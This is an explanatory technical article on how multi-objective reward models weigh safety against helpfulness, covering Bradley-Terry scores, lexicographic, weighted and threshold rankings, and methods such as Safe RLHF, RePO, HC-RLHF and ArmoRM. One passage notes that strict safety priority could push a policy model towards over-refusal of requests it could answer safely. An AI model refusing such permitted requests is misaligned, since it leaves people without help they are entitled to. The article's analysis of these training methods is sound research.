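# Testing whether multi-objective reward models rank safety above helpfulness

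## What would it mean for a reward model to rank safety first?

A reward model assigns a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers of large language models use these scores in place of human judges, who could never read all the responses that training produces. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a limited number of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict their preferences. They then train a language model, called the policy model, to write responses that score well. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several responses.

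Many reward models give one score for overall quality. A multi-objective reward model gives several, typically including one for helpfulness and one for safety, and combines them with a formula. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate model for each of these two qualities. In ArmoRM, a small network uses the prompt to set the weight of each quality. Developers of such systems often say or imply that safety comes first. That claim is meaningful only when one response is safer and the other is more helpful, and even then it can mean several things.

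### How a reward model learns from comparisons

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) briefly describes the standard way to build a reward model, which is to start with a pretrained language model and add an output that produces a single number, the score. Each training example contains a prompt, the response that a person preferred, and the response that the person rejected. The data don't include correct scores, so the model is trained to produce scores that fit these comparisons.

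The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the model puts the probability that a person prefers A at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the following quantity, averaged over all the triples, as small as possible:

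loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the preferred response already scores two points higher than the other, the loss is about 0.13 and the correction is small, whereas if it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is large. Over many examples, the gaps between scores come to roughly match how consistently people chose one kind of response over another.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding five points to every score changes nothing. A score therefore has no natural zero, and no particular value means "safe". Dai and colleagues add safe and unsafe labels when training their cost model, which scores harmfulness, to give it a meaningful zero. The formula also sets no upper or lower limit on scores. The lack of a natural zero and the lack of limits both restrict what a designer can promise about a combined score.

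### Why developers separate safety from helpfulness

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic encountered the conflict between safety and helpfulness early. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), they describe policy models that were much less useful, which they attribute to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Beyond the first turn of a dialogue, those models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful query might look like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

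Dai and colleagues intervened earlier, when people label the data. Their example is the question of how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and explains the legal risks, while the other answers in full and is better organised. An annotator who has to pick a single winner must privately weigh the quality of the answer against its harmfulness, and another annotator may weigh them differently. Dai and colleagues instead had annotators compare the responses separately on helpfulness, where the full answer wins, and on harmlessness, where the refusal wins. Annotators also marked each response as safe or unsafe, and a response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

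Annotators agreed somewhat more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.00% and 66.53% of the time, respectively) than when they gave one overall verdict (61.65%). The improvement is useful, but agreement of about two-thirds still leaves plenty of noise in both sets of labels, so a small difference between two learned safety scores may mean very little.

When a single score covers both helpfulness and safety, the reward model weighs one against the other, and nobody has chosen how much each counts. Tanwar and Atanasova illustrate this with an email request that could amount to a breach of privacy. They trained one reward model on helpfulness data, one on harmlessness data and one on both. The harmlessness model scored a refusal above an informative reply. The other two scored the informative reply higher, though the mixed model gave it a lower score than the helpfulness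 model did.

Developers have since begun using separate scores in their own training. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward with one component for safety and another for helpfulness. The usual training algorithms maximise a single number, so someone still has to decide how much each score counts and write a rule that combines them. The advantage is that the rule is now explicit and anyone with access to the scores can test it.

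### Three ways to rank a conflict pair

Testing such a rule requires conflict pairs, in which one response to a prompt scores higher on helpfulness and the other scores higher on safety. The refusal and the full answer in the serial-killer example are a conflict pair. If one response is both safer and more helpful, almost any sensible rule prefers it, so comparing them doesn't show which objective the rule puts first. The safety gap is the difference in safety between the two responses, and the helpfulness gap is the difference in helpfulness.

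A lexicographic ranking puts the safer response first, no matter how much more helpful the other one is. Helpfulness decides the order only when the two responses are equally safe. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letters of two words matter only if their first letters match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* describes a preference of this kind as giving one good "absolute priority" over another.

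A compensatory ranking lets enough helpfulness make up for a loss of safety. The simplest version is a weighted sum, h + w·s, where h is the helpfulness score, s the safety score and w the weight on safety.

A threshold ranking uses a cutoff on the safety scale. Any response below the cutoff ranks behind every response above it. Helpfulness alone determines the order of responses above the cutoff. Designers can choose how to order responses below it; here, safer responses rank higher.

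The table applies the three rules to four imagined responses to the serial-killer question, with made-up scores from 1 to 10. The threshold is a safety score of 5, and the weighted sum is h + 0.5·s.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Lexicographic place | Threshold place | Weighted sum (place) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6.0 (4) |
| Refusal with legal risks and a crisis line | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8.5 (3) |
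| Summary of what criminologists know about killers' lives | 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 10.5 (2) |
| Full answer | 2 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 11.0 (1) |

Any two of these responses form a conflict pair, so there are six pairs. The reversal rate is the share of conflict pairs in which the less safe response gets the higher score. It is 0% for the lexicographic ranking and 100% for this weighted sum, which puts the full answer at the top. It is 50% for the threshold ranking, which puts the less safe response ahead in three pairs, but only where both responses are safe enough. That rate would alarm someone who expected strict priority, even though the threshold ranking never puts a response that isn't safe enough ahead of one that is.

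The lexicographic ranking puts the bare refusal first, although many people would prefer the criminology summary. A policy model that learned from such a ranking could drift towards over-refusal, declining requests it could have answered safely.

With w = 1, the criminology summary ranks first with 14 points, but the full answer still beats the bare refusal by 12 to 11, which someone who looked only at the top response would miss. With w = 4, the weighted sum gives exactly the lexicographic order.

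*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) compares the same three rules on a route-planning problem. An agent has to reach a target, and the shortest path crosses an unsafe region. A lexicographic rule sends the agent around the region. In the paper's example, a weighted penalty for risk gives a shorter path that spends some time inside it. A limit on risk sends the agent around if it is set to zero, but permits the shortcut if it is looser.

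Phrases such as "safety first" can refer to different rules, and one paper may contain two. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025) present *SPA*, a method that trains a language model on its own ratings of its responses. They define "priority alignment" as meeting a safety threshold before optimising a second goal, which is a threshold rule. But they build their training pairs using the lexicographic rule. A response with a safety score of 10 counts as better than one with a score of 9, however much more helpful the second is, even if both are well above any reasonable threshold.

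### What a single number can represent

Training usually needs one number per response, but in the general case one number cannot represent a lexicographic ranking. A utility representation is a function that assigns each option a real number so that better options always get higher numbers. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that lexicographic preferences have no such representation, as Mandler (2020) recounts in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*.

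Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, gives a short proof that needs only two levels of helpfulness, low and high, as long as safety can take any real value. The proof starts by assuming a suitable scoring function U exists.

1. At every safety level x, the more helpful response must score higher, so U(x, high) is greater than U(x, low). The two numbers mark out an interval of positive length on the number line.
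2. If safety level y is higher than x, even the unhelpful response at y must beat the helpful one at x. The interval for y therefore lies entirely above the interval for x, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains at least one fraction (a rational number), and intervals that do not overlap contain different fractions. Each safety level can thus have a fraction of its own.
4. There are more real numbers than fractions, in the sense that no list can contain all the reals while a list can contain all the fractions. So there are not enough fractions to go round, and U cannot exist.

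The result is less of a barrier on a computer, which stores scores to a limited number of digits and so can produce only finitely many pairs of safety and helpfulness scores. Dean also proves that a utility function can represent any complete, transitive preference over a countable set of options, one whose members could be put in a list. (Transitive means that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.) Some function must therefore put all the computer's score pairs in lexicographic order. Debreu's theorem rules out a formula that would work at every level of precision.

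Another option is to keep safety and helpfulness as two separate numbers. According to Mandler, John Chipman showed in 1960 that an ordered list of utility functions can represent any preference if one compares the first entries, then the second, and so on. A lexicographic ranking of safety and helpfulness needs a list of only two. Keeping two numbers works well for choosing among finished responses, or for building training pairs as Huang and colleagues do. It is harder in reinforcement learning because, although algorithms for lexicographic goals exist, Shakerinava and colleagues say that such optimisation remains challenging.

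Debreu's obstacle does not apply to a threshold ranking, even on continuous scales. One can score responses above the safety line by their helpfulness, compressed into the range between 0 and 1, and the rest by their safety, compressed into the range between −1 and 0. This gives a single number that orders responses correctly, but it jumps at the line, so a tiny error in the safety score can move a response from near the top to near the bottom.

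Strict priority has a further problem when the scores come from a trained model. Helpfulness is supposed to decide between equally safe responses, but two responses will almost never have exactly the same safety score, so the ranking almost always depends on safety alone. For helpfulness to affect a lexicographic ranking more often, somebody has to decide which differences in safety are too small to count, for instance by rounding the scores.

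### How large the weight must be

Once there is a smallest safety gap that counts, an ordinary weighted sum can produce a lexicographic ranking, provided that helpfulness has a limited range. Take a conflict pair in which A is safer and B is more helpful. Write Δs for the safety gap and Δh for the helpfulness gap, both positive. The difference between the combined scores is

[h(A) + w·s(A)] − [h(B) + w·s(B)] = w·Δs − Δh.

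The safer response wins exactly when w·Δs is larger than Δh, or in other words when w > Δh / Δs. To make sure that it wins in every conflict pair, the weight has to cover the worst case, where the helpfulness gap is as large as it can be and the safety gap as small as it can be. If H is the largest possible helpfulness gap and δ the smallest safety gap that counts, the condition is

w > H / δ.

If two responses are equally safe, the safety terms cancel and helpfulness decides, as the lexicographic rule requires.

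Huang and colleagues prove a version of this bound in an appendix. Their scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so the smallest safety gap is 1, the largest helpfulness gap is 9, and any safety weight w above 9 is enough. Take a response with safety 5 and helpfulness 1, and another with safety 4 and helpfulness 10. At w = 10, the safer response wins 51 to 50. At w = 9, they tie at 46. At w = 5, the less safe response wins 30 to 26. The published bound requires a weight above 20 because it uses twice the largest absolute helpfulness score instead of the actual range.

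A much smaller safety weight is enough for the four responses in the table. The pair that requires the largest weight is the bare refusal and the refusal with legal risks, which differ by three points in helpfulness and one in safety, so any weight above 3 ranks all four lexicographically. A test on those four responses would show perfect safety priority at w = 4, although the same formula would misrank other pairs scored on the same scales.

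The bound also depends on how finely safety varies, as results from the same paper happen to show. Huang and colleagues compare training methods by a weighted average of harmlessness and helpfulness, with weights of 5, 10 and 20 on harmlessness. One method, Self-Criticism, averaged 9.65 for harmlessness and 7.68 for helpfulness. A version of another, Reward Soups, was safer but less helpful, at 9.80 and 5.94. Self-Criticism ranks higher at weights of 5 and 10, and Reward Soups ranks higher at 20, because a gain of 0.15 in harmlessness outweighs a loss of 1.74 in helpfulness only if harmlessness counts more than 11.6 times as much. A weight of 10 therefore guarantees that safety comes first when scores are whole numbers, but not when they are averages, which can differ by much less than 1.

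The same applies to learned scores, which vary continuously. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. If safety gaps below 0.1 are ignored, the weight must exceed 10. If gaps of 0.01 matter, it must exceed 100, and a safety difference of 0.01 then outweighs the whole range of helpfulness. Annotators often disagree about safety, so a difference that small may be noise. A very large weight preserves the order of the safety scores even where that order is wrong. If helpfulness has no upper limit, as with raw Bradley-Terry scores, there is no finite H, and no weight is large enough for every possible pair.

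Even a weight that satisfies the bound guarantees that safety ranks first only in comparisons between individual responses, whereas reinforcement learning compares policy models by their average reward. Suppose scores are whole numbers and w = 10. A policy model that always scores 10 for safety and 6 for helpfulness averages a reward of 106. Another that always scores 7 for helpfulness, but scores 9 instead of 10 for safety in one response out of twenty, averages 106.5. Its small helpfulness gain on every response outweighs its occasional loss of safety, even though the weight ranks each conflict pair correctly.

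Shakerinava and colleagues formulate an axiom, Safety First, that forbids this kind of exchange for a critically unsafe outcome. Under it, any chance of that outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. They show that such preferences violate continuity, one of the standard assumptions behind single-number utilities, and that representing them requires a utility made of two numbers. They concede that lexicographic goals suit only cases where the goals cannot be traded off, and that these may be less common in practice.

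For a reward model in practice, the useful question is therefore how much helpfulness offsets one unit of lost safety in the combined score. In a weighted sum, this exchange rate is w. But w is hard to interpret without knowing the scales of the two scores, since doubling every safety score doubles the effect of the same weight. A better measure is the range of safety and helpfulness gaps over which the safer response stays ahead. If both scores run from 0 to 1 and w = 2, the safer response always scores higher when the safety gap is above 0.5. At a safety gap of 0.2, a helpfulness gap of more than 0.4 reverses the order. Where the weights change with the prompt, as in ArmoRM, the exchange rate changes too, so one has to measure it for each prompt.

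## Can helpfulness outweigh the cost model in Safe RLHF?

The stated goal of Safe RLHF is to make the policy model as helpful as possible while keeping each response within a safety limit, which amounts to a threshold ranking. But its training procedure subtracts a penalty for harm from the helpfulness score, so a large enough gain in helpfulness outweighs the penalty.

### How the cost model gets its zero

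Dai and colleagues use the standard Bradley-Terry loss to train a reward model, R, on the annotators' helpfulness comparisons. They train the cost model, C, on both the harmlessness comparisons and the safe and unsafe labels. Both models start as LLaMA-7B, Meta's 2023 language model, with a new last layer that outputs a single number.

The cost model's loss has two parts. If a is the more harmful response in a pair and b the less harmful one, the loss for that pair is

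loss = −log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − [log σ(s(a)·C(a)) + log σ(s(b)·C(b))],

where s is +1 for a response that annotators marked unsafe and −1 for one they marked safe. The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the part in brackets gives the scale its zero. Dai and colleagues explain it with a virtual response that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an unsafe response is more harmful than the virtual one with probability σ(C), and a safe response is less harmful than it with probability σ(−C). Each label therefore works like one more comparison, against a response that nobody has to write.

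Suppose the cost model gives the refusal in the serial-killer example a cost of −1 and the full answer a cost of +1. The comparison contributes 0.13 to the loss and each label contributes 0.31, for a total of 0.75. If both costs were two points higher, at +1 and +3, the comparison would still contribute 0.13. But the refusal's positive cost would put it on the unsafe side, so its label would contribute 1.31. The full answer's label would contribute 0.05, for a total of 1.49.

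In 2023, Safe RLHF's unified cost model, trained on data from all three rounds of the project, ranked 70.44% of test pairs correctly and classified 85.83% of responses correctly as safe or unsafe. The unified reward model ranked 73.95% of pairs correctly. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) trained a cost model on the same project's public data, starting from a newer but smaller Llama model. Its accuracy was similar, at 66.57% for ranking and 85.99% for classification. In both cases, the sign of the cost is more reliable than the order of two costs, but about one response in seven still gets the wrong sign.

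### From every response to the average

Written out, the stated goal is to

maximise the average of R, subject to C ≤ 0 for every response to every prompt.

Under this goal, no amount of helpfulness could justify a response with a positive cost. Dai and colleagues say that reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee a cost of zero or less for every possible response, so in training they require only that the average cost stay at or below a limit. They set the limit at 0 in the first round of training and at −3 in the second and third.

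A set of responses can meet a limit on average cost even if one of them is very harmful. If nine responses score −2 on the cost model and a tenth scores +10, the average is −0.8, which satisfies a limit of 0. A stricter limit doesn't forbid the harmful response, because lower scores on the other responses can still offset it. For example, a limit of −3 rules out the first set but allows nine responses at −5 and one at +10, which average −3.5.

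Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation" and point out that it can leave some responses too restrictive and others unsafe. When they scored the released Safe RLHF model's responses with the released cost model, the average cost was −12.50, far below any limit used in training, but 9.42% of the responses had a positive cost.

They also trained models on prompts where the average cost was below zero even though nearly half of the responses were unsafe. The average constraint was therefore satisfied from the start, so it put little pressure on the models to produce fewer unsafe responses. Towards the end of their Safe RLHF runs, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe.

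Later work still builds on the average constraint. For example, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward against cost as the language model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

### What the training signal prefers within a pair

To train under the constraint, Dai and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which turns the constraint into a penalty of adjustable size. Each response gets a combined score of R − λC. The policy model learns to maximise the average of this score, while a separate rule adjusts λ.

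This is a weighted sum like the one in the previous section, with λ as the exchange rate. In a conflict pair where U is unsafe but more helpful and S is safe, U gets the higher score when

R(U) − R(S) > λ·(C(U) − C(S)),

or in other words when the reward gap is larger than λ times the cost gap.

Suppose the unsafe response U has a reward of 6 and a cost of +1, while the safe response S has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. If the score is reward minus λ times cost, the ranking flips at λ = 2.5, because U's reward is 5 higher and its cost is 2 higher. U scores higher at λ = 1, by 5 to 2, and S scores higher at λ = 4, also by 5 to 2.

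The boundary at zero doesn't affect this comparison. A pair with costs of −3 and −5 has the same cost gap of 2 as the pair with costs of +1 and −1, so cost has the same effect on both rankings. A threshold ranking would rank the two safe responses by helpfulness and the other pair by safety. A high λ can't guarantee lexicographic order either, since the rewards are raw Bradley-Terry scores, which have no fixed range.

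The full training signal also includes a penalty for drifting away from the original language model, which can tip a close pair either way.

During training, λ itself changes. After each step, Dai and colleagues apply the rule

ln λ(new) = ln λ + α·λ·(average cost − limit),

where α sets the speed of adjustment. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises. Once the average is below the limit, λ falls, which they intend as protection against optimising too hard for harmlessness. The table follows the example pair through seven updates, using the settings of their third training round (λ starts at 1, α = 0.04, limit −3) and made-up average costs.

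| Update | Average cost | λ after update | Unsafe response | Safe response | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 | Unsafe |
| 1 | +2 | 1.22 | 4.78 | 2.22 | Unsafe |
| 2 | +2 | 1.56 | 4.44 | 2.56 | Unsafe |
| 3 | +2 | 2.13 | 3.87 | 3.13 | Unsafe |
| 4 | +2 | 3.26 | 2.74 | 4.26 | Safe |
| 5 | −4 | 2.86 | 3.14 | 3.86 | Safe |
| 6 | −4 | 2.55 | 3.45 | 3.55 | Safe |
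| 7 | −4 | 2.31 | 3.69 | 3.31 | Unsafe |

The ranking changes twice, although the responses and their rewards and costs stay the same. By the seventh update, the policy model is safe enough on average, and the unsafe response ranks higher again.

The reward model and cost model of Safe RLHF therefore have no fixed joint ranking of conflict pairs, so a reversal rate on these pairs means little unless the tester also reports λ. A more informative test would compute the λ at which each pair's order flips and compare those values with the ones λ took during training.

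### Penalising each unsafe response

Peng and colleagues propose rectified policy optimization (RePO), which applies the penalty to each response separately and only when its cost is positive. The combined score becomes

R − λ·max(C, 0).

If both responses are safe, neither has a penalty and the more helpful one wins, as in a threshold ranking. If only one is safe, the order can differ, because the unsafe response wins when its reward exceeds the safe response's by more than its penalty, λ·C(U).

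In the example pair, the order now flips at λ = 5 instead of 2.5, because the safe response no longer gets credit for a cost below zero. For the same λ, RePO is therefore more lenient towards this unsafe response than Safe RLHF. RePO becomes stricter over time because λ never falls. Each update raises λ in proportion to the average of max(C, 0), which safe responses cannot push below zero. Peng and colleagues prove that, with no ceiling on λ, the rectified problem is equivalent to the original goal of keeping every response's cost at or below zero.

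In practice, Safe RLHF caps λ to stop it from growing out of control. For its 7-billion-parameter model, it keeps λ between 1 and 15 and multiplies the reward part of the objective by 0.1. One unit of cost above zero therefore offsets roughly 10 to 150 units of reward, which keeps the safe response first in the example pair throughout training. But if an unsafe response has a cost of only 0.01, a reward gap of more than 1.5 still puts it ahead, even with λ at 15. These figures follow from the formula, which the actual updates match only approximately because they use estimates of how much better or worse a response did than expected.

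RePO produced fewer unsafe responses than Safe RLHF. Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, 96.08% of RePO's responses had a cost at or below zero, meaning the cost model classed them as safe, compared with 90.58% for Safe RLHF. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 91.46% and 76.74%. The same cost model was also used in training, so these scores favour any method that fits its errors. However, GPT-4o, a separate model from OpenAI, also rated RePO's responses safe more often. For the larger model, it rated 72.03% of them safe, compared with 51.16% for Safe RLHF.

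Some of RePO's improvement over Safe RLHF may come from differences in training settings, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the rectified penalty alone. In the settings they list for the smaller model, RePO's learning rate is two and a half times as high as Safe RLHF's, and a reduced weight on reward is listed only for RePO.

### Stronger guarantees about the average

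Another weakness of Safe RLHF is that training uses a limited sample of prompts, so the measured average cost may be below the limit by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF. During training, HC-RLHF requires the average cost plus a safety margin of K times the standard deviation of the costs to stay below the limit. After training, it tests the model on held-out prompts and calculates a statistical upper bound on the average cost. If the bound is too high, it returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

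The user chooses an acceptable probability of failure, and the guarantee holds as long as the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. With that probability set at 10%, none of 30 trials produced a model that failed. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time.

The guarantee limits only the average cost, so safe responses can still offset harmful ones. Suppose a model answers 4,000 test prompts, the number that Chittepu and colleagues set aside in one experiment, and nine in ten responses have a cost of −2 while the rest have a cost of +10. The average is −0.8, with an upper bound of about −0.73 at 90% confidence, so the model passes a limit of 0 despite giving 400 very harmful responses.

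Within a pair, HC-RLHF changes the exchange rate but keeps the ranking compensatory. Their formula for the training signal implies that λ in the comparison above becomes

λ·(1 + K·(m − average cost) / standard deviation),

where m is the midpoint between the pair's two costs. The effective rate is higher for pairs that are more harmful than the model's average and lower for pairs that are less harmful. If the average cost is −5, the standard deviation 5 and K = 0.5, the order of the example pair flips at λ = 1.67 instead of 2.5.

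HC-RLHF also drops the safe and unsafe labels from the cost model's loss and keeps only the Bradley-Terry comparisons, so a cost of zero need not match the annotators' boundary between safe and unsafe responses. A guarantee that the average cost is below zero is much weaker if zero doesn't mark that boundary.

Some of the same researchers later studied rare but severe harms, which barely affect a model's average cost, in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). Their method, RAD, compares the distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model, percentile by percentile, and can give extra weight to the most harmful percentiles. Each response still receives its reward plus λ times a bonus for low cost, so enough extra reward can outweigh the bonus.

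The constraint also adds up the improvements across percentiles without subtracting the percentiles that got worse, so it does not by itself guarantee an improvement at every level of harm. In tests, the cost model rated 97% of responses safe for the version that counts only the most harmful tail, 93% for Safe RLHF, 92% for equal weighting, and 88% for a version focused on a single percentile.

### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

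Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing λ with a fixed one, which they set at 20. They describe harmlessness as "non-negotiable". Their objective is

average reward − λ·max(average cost − limit, 0).

The formula resembles RePO's, but the maximum applies to the average cost of a batch, so it enforces safety, in the paper's words, "in expectation (not per-sample)". If a batch is above the limit, the signal for each response is R − 20C, and the unsafe response in the example pair would need a reward more than 40 higher than the safe one's to win. If the batch is below the limit, the penalty disappears and the more helpful response wins, however harmful it is. Cost's weight relative to reward therefore switches between 20 and 0, whereas in Safe RLHF that weight, λ, can become small but never reaches zero.

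The paper is not entirely clear about the limit. Its costs run from 0 to 1, and one appendix uses 0.5 as the boundary. But the settings table lists limits of −0.4 and −0.5. The minus sign may be a convention carried over from Safe RLHF. If the limits were negative, no batch could satisfy them, and the method would amount to a weighted sum with a constant weight of 20.

"Certifiable" refers to a theorem. If no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value, a fixed λ of at least R_max/ε keeps the average cost at most ε above the limit. This resembles the bound H/δ in the previous section, but it applies to the average cost, not to individual responses. The proof also assumes that the best permitted policy has an average reward of at least zero, which Bradley-Terry scores don't ensure. In their experiments, Pandit and colleagues chose λ by trial, without using R_max.

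They do penalise individual responses when selecting among finished ones. For each prompt, the policy model generates ten candidates, and the selection rule picks the one with the highest value of R − λ·max(C − limit, 0). This can reverse the order of a conflict pair in the same way as RePO's formula. On 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the selected responses safe, compared with 49 when the candidates came from Safe RLHF. The policy models also differed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the selection rule alone.

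Pandit and colleagues also criticize the cost model itself. They argue that comparisons can overwhelm the safety labels. Five responses to a prompt form ten pairs but have only five labels, and in their toy example this pushes a safe response's cost from below zero to about +0.1. However, the example counts each label once per response, while the loss that Dai and colleagues published counts the labels again in every pair. With one label term for each comparison, the same example gives the response a cost of −0.45, which is in the safe range.

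Their experimental evidence is harder to dismiss. On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data, they found that its cost model correctly marked all 534 unsafe responses as unsafe, but also marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe. Its overall accuracy was 57.8%, far below the 85.83% that Dai and colleagues reported. Neither paper explains the discrepancy. A shift in all the costs, or a different cutoff, could produce this pattern even if the cost model ranked responses well.

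Pandit and colleagues also give examples in which alarming words seem to drive the score. One response said that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and recommended a locksmith, yet it was rated unsafe. These errors matter for conflict pairs because a refusal often names the harmful act. If the cost model scores the refusal as more harmful than it is, the cost gap shrinks or changes sign, and a higher λ can then make the ranking worse.

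Their replacement is a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels. After training on Safe RLHF's data, it classified 970 of the 1,000 test examples correctly. But Dai and colleagues had tried a safety classifier as the cost signal in 2023 and found it much less effective at making responses harmless, so whether to drop comparisons is not settled. A cost between 0 and 1 also makes it hard to distinguish a harmful response from a catastrophic one, since both may score close to 1.

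To separate the effects of the two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained policy models with each combination and tested them on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of requests designed to elicit harmful responses. Human evaluators judged 57.0% of responses safe with Safe RLHF's original components, 67.5% with only the new penalty, 71.0% with only the new cost model, and 91.5% with both changes.

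## Can helpfulness outweigh safety in gated, threshold and product scores?

Safe RLHF changes the weight it gives safety relative to helpfulness during training, but at any given moment it uses the same weight for every prompt. Other designs set the weight for each prompt, add a cutoff, or multiply the two scores. The published formulas show that unsafe responses lose under these designs only in certain conditions, which differ greatly between designs, although developers often describe unsafe responses as simply losing.

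### How ArmoRM sets its weights

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM in two stages. In the first, they took an existing reward model based on Meta's Llama-3 8B, left its parameters unchanged, and trained a new layer on top to predict 19 ratings of a single response. The ratings cover qualities such as helpfulness, correctness, honesty and the readability of code. They rescaled each rating to run from 0 to 1.

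Only one of the 19 objectives, beavertails-is-safe, concerns safety. It is named after BeaverTails, a public dataset that labels every response as safe (1) or unsafe (0). About 30,000 of the roughly 585,000 training examples, or 5%, have this label. The labels don't record severity, so a mildly harmful response and instructions for making a bomb both count as 0. A large gap between two safety scores therefore means that one response is much more likely to count as safe, not that it is much less harmful.

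The second stage adds the gating layer, a small network that sets the weight of each objective. Its only input is the reward model's internal representation of the prompt, and it outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. Wang and colleagues considered fixed weights too rigid. They thought safety should have a large weight when a prompt easily draws unsafe responses, so that those responses rank below safe ones, but that safety matters less when a user wants help with a maths problem.

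The training procedure doesn't enforce this. The gating layer learns from about a million preference pairs in ten datasets, using the standard Bradley-Terry loss while the rest of the model stays fixed. This loss favours the weights that best predict people's choices. It has no term for safety, so ranking a dangerous response first adds no more to the loss than misranking two essays by the same margin. If annotators preferred a detailed but risky answer to a cautious one, training tends to lower the safety weight for similar prompts. Only two of the ten datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, contain harmful material that their creators selected to teach models which responses are safe, and together they supply less than a fifth of the pairs.

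Wang and colleagues also correct for length, because most of the 19 scores tend to be higher for wordier responses. They subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective's score, including safety. They choose the multiple so that the corrected score no longer correlates with verbosity on a reference dataset.

### How large the safety weight has to be

Leave the verbosity correction aside for now, and assume that all scores lie between 0 and 1. Let A be the safer response and B the one that does better on the other objectives. Write w for the weight on safety, δ for the safety gap, and g for B's average lead on the other 18 objectives, weighted by their importance for this prompt. Those objectives share the remaining weight of 1 − w, so A wins when

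w·δ > (1 − w)·g.

Suppose safety has a weight of 0.3, A leads by 0.8 on safety and B leads by 0.4 on the other objectives. Safety adds 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to A's side, and the other objectives add 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 to B's. B wins despite being less safe, even though A's lead in safety is twice as large as B's lead on the other objectives.

To guarantee that A wins, the weight has to cover the worst case, in which B's lead is 1. The condition then becomes

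w > 1 / (1 + δ).

To guarantee that the safer response scores higher, the safety weight must exceed 0.56 when the safety gap is 0.8 and 0.83 when the gap is 0.2. With a weight of 0.5 or less, no safety gap is large enough. The gating layer can't remove the problem by learning a very large weight, because its final softmax function never gives one objective all of the weight. At a weight of 0.9, for example, the guarantee covers only safety gaps above 0.11.

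The worst case is extreme because it requires B to score 1 and A to score 0 on every other objective with any weight. In the example, where B's lead is 0.4, a safety weight of 0.34 would be enough. But the layer that predicts the ratings is linear, so its predictions can fall below 0 or above 1, and a real gap could be larger than the derivation allows.

The exchange rate, w / (1 − w), is 0.43 in the example but varies with the prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing reward models, therefore doesn't reduce ArmoRM's gating layer to one fixed direction.

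The verbosity correction can change the order again. In a blog post about ArmoRM, Wang, Xiong and colleagues list the three largest final weights by magnitude for a prompt that asks for synonyms of "beautiful": 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction following. The correction makes the verbosity weight negative, so wordier responses lose points.

In the example above, B won by 0.04. If B were also more verbose by 0.5, a weight of −0.109 would lower B's score by about 0.054, and A would win by 0.014, but only because it was shorter. If A were the wordier response, as a refusal that explains the risks might be, the same correction would increase B's lead. In a test that always pairs short refusals with long harmful answers, a penalty on length could therefore look like a preference for safety.

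### A dangerous response to a harmless prompt

The gating layer sets its weights without any information about the response. Two responses to the same prompt therefore get the same weights, so the safety weight can't rise when one of them is dangerous.

Suppose someone asks how to get a bathroom really clean, and the safety weight is 0.05 because nothing in the question suggests danger. One response recommends mixing two products that together give off a toxic gas, while the other gives safe but less thorough advice. Even the largest possible safety gap, 1, gives the safe response an advantage of only 0.05. If the dangerous response leads by 0.06 on the other objectives, which carry the remaining 0.95 of the weight, that lead adds 0.057, so the dangerous response wins.

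The weights in the blog post show that such a low figure is plausible. Safety isn't among the three largest weights for the synonyms prompt, so its weight is at most 0.079. A weight that low is reasonable for a question about synonyms, but it means the safety score would have little effect if a response contained something harmful.

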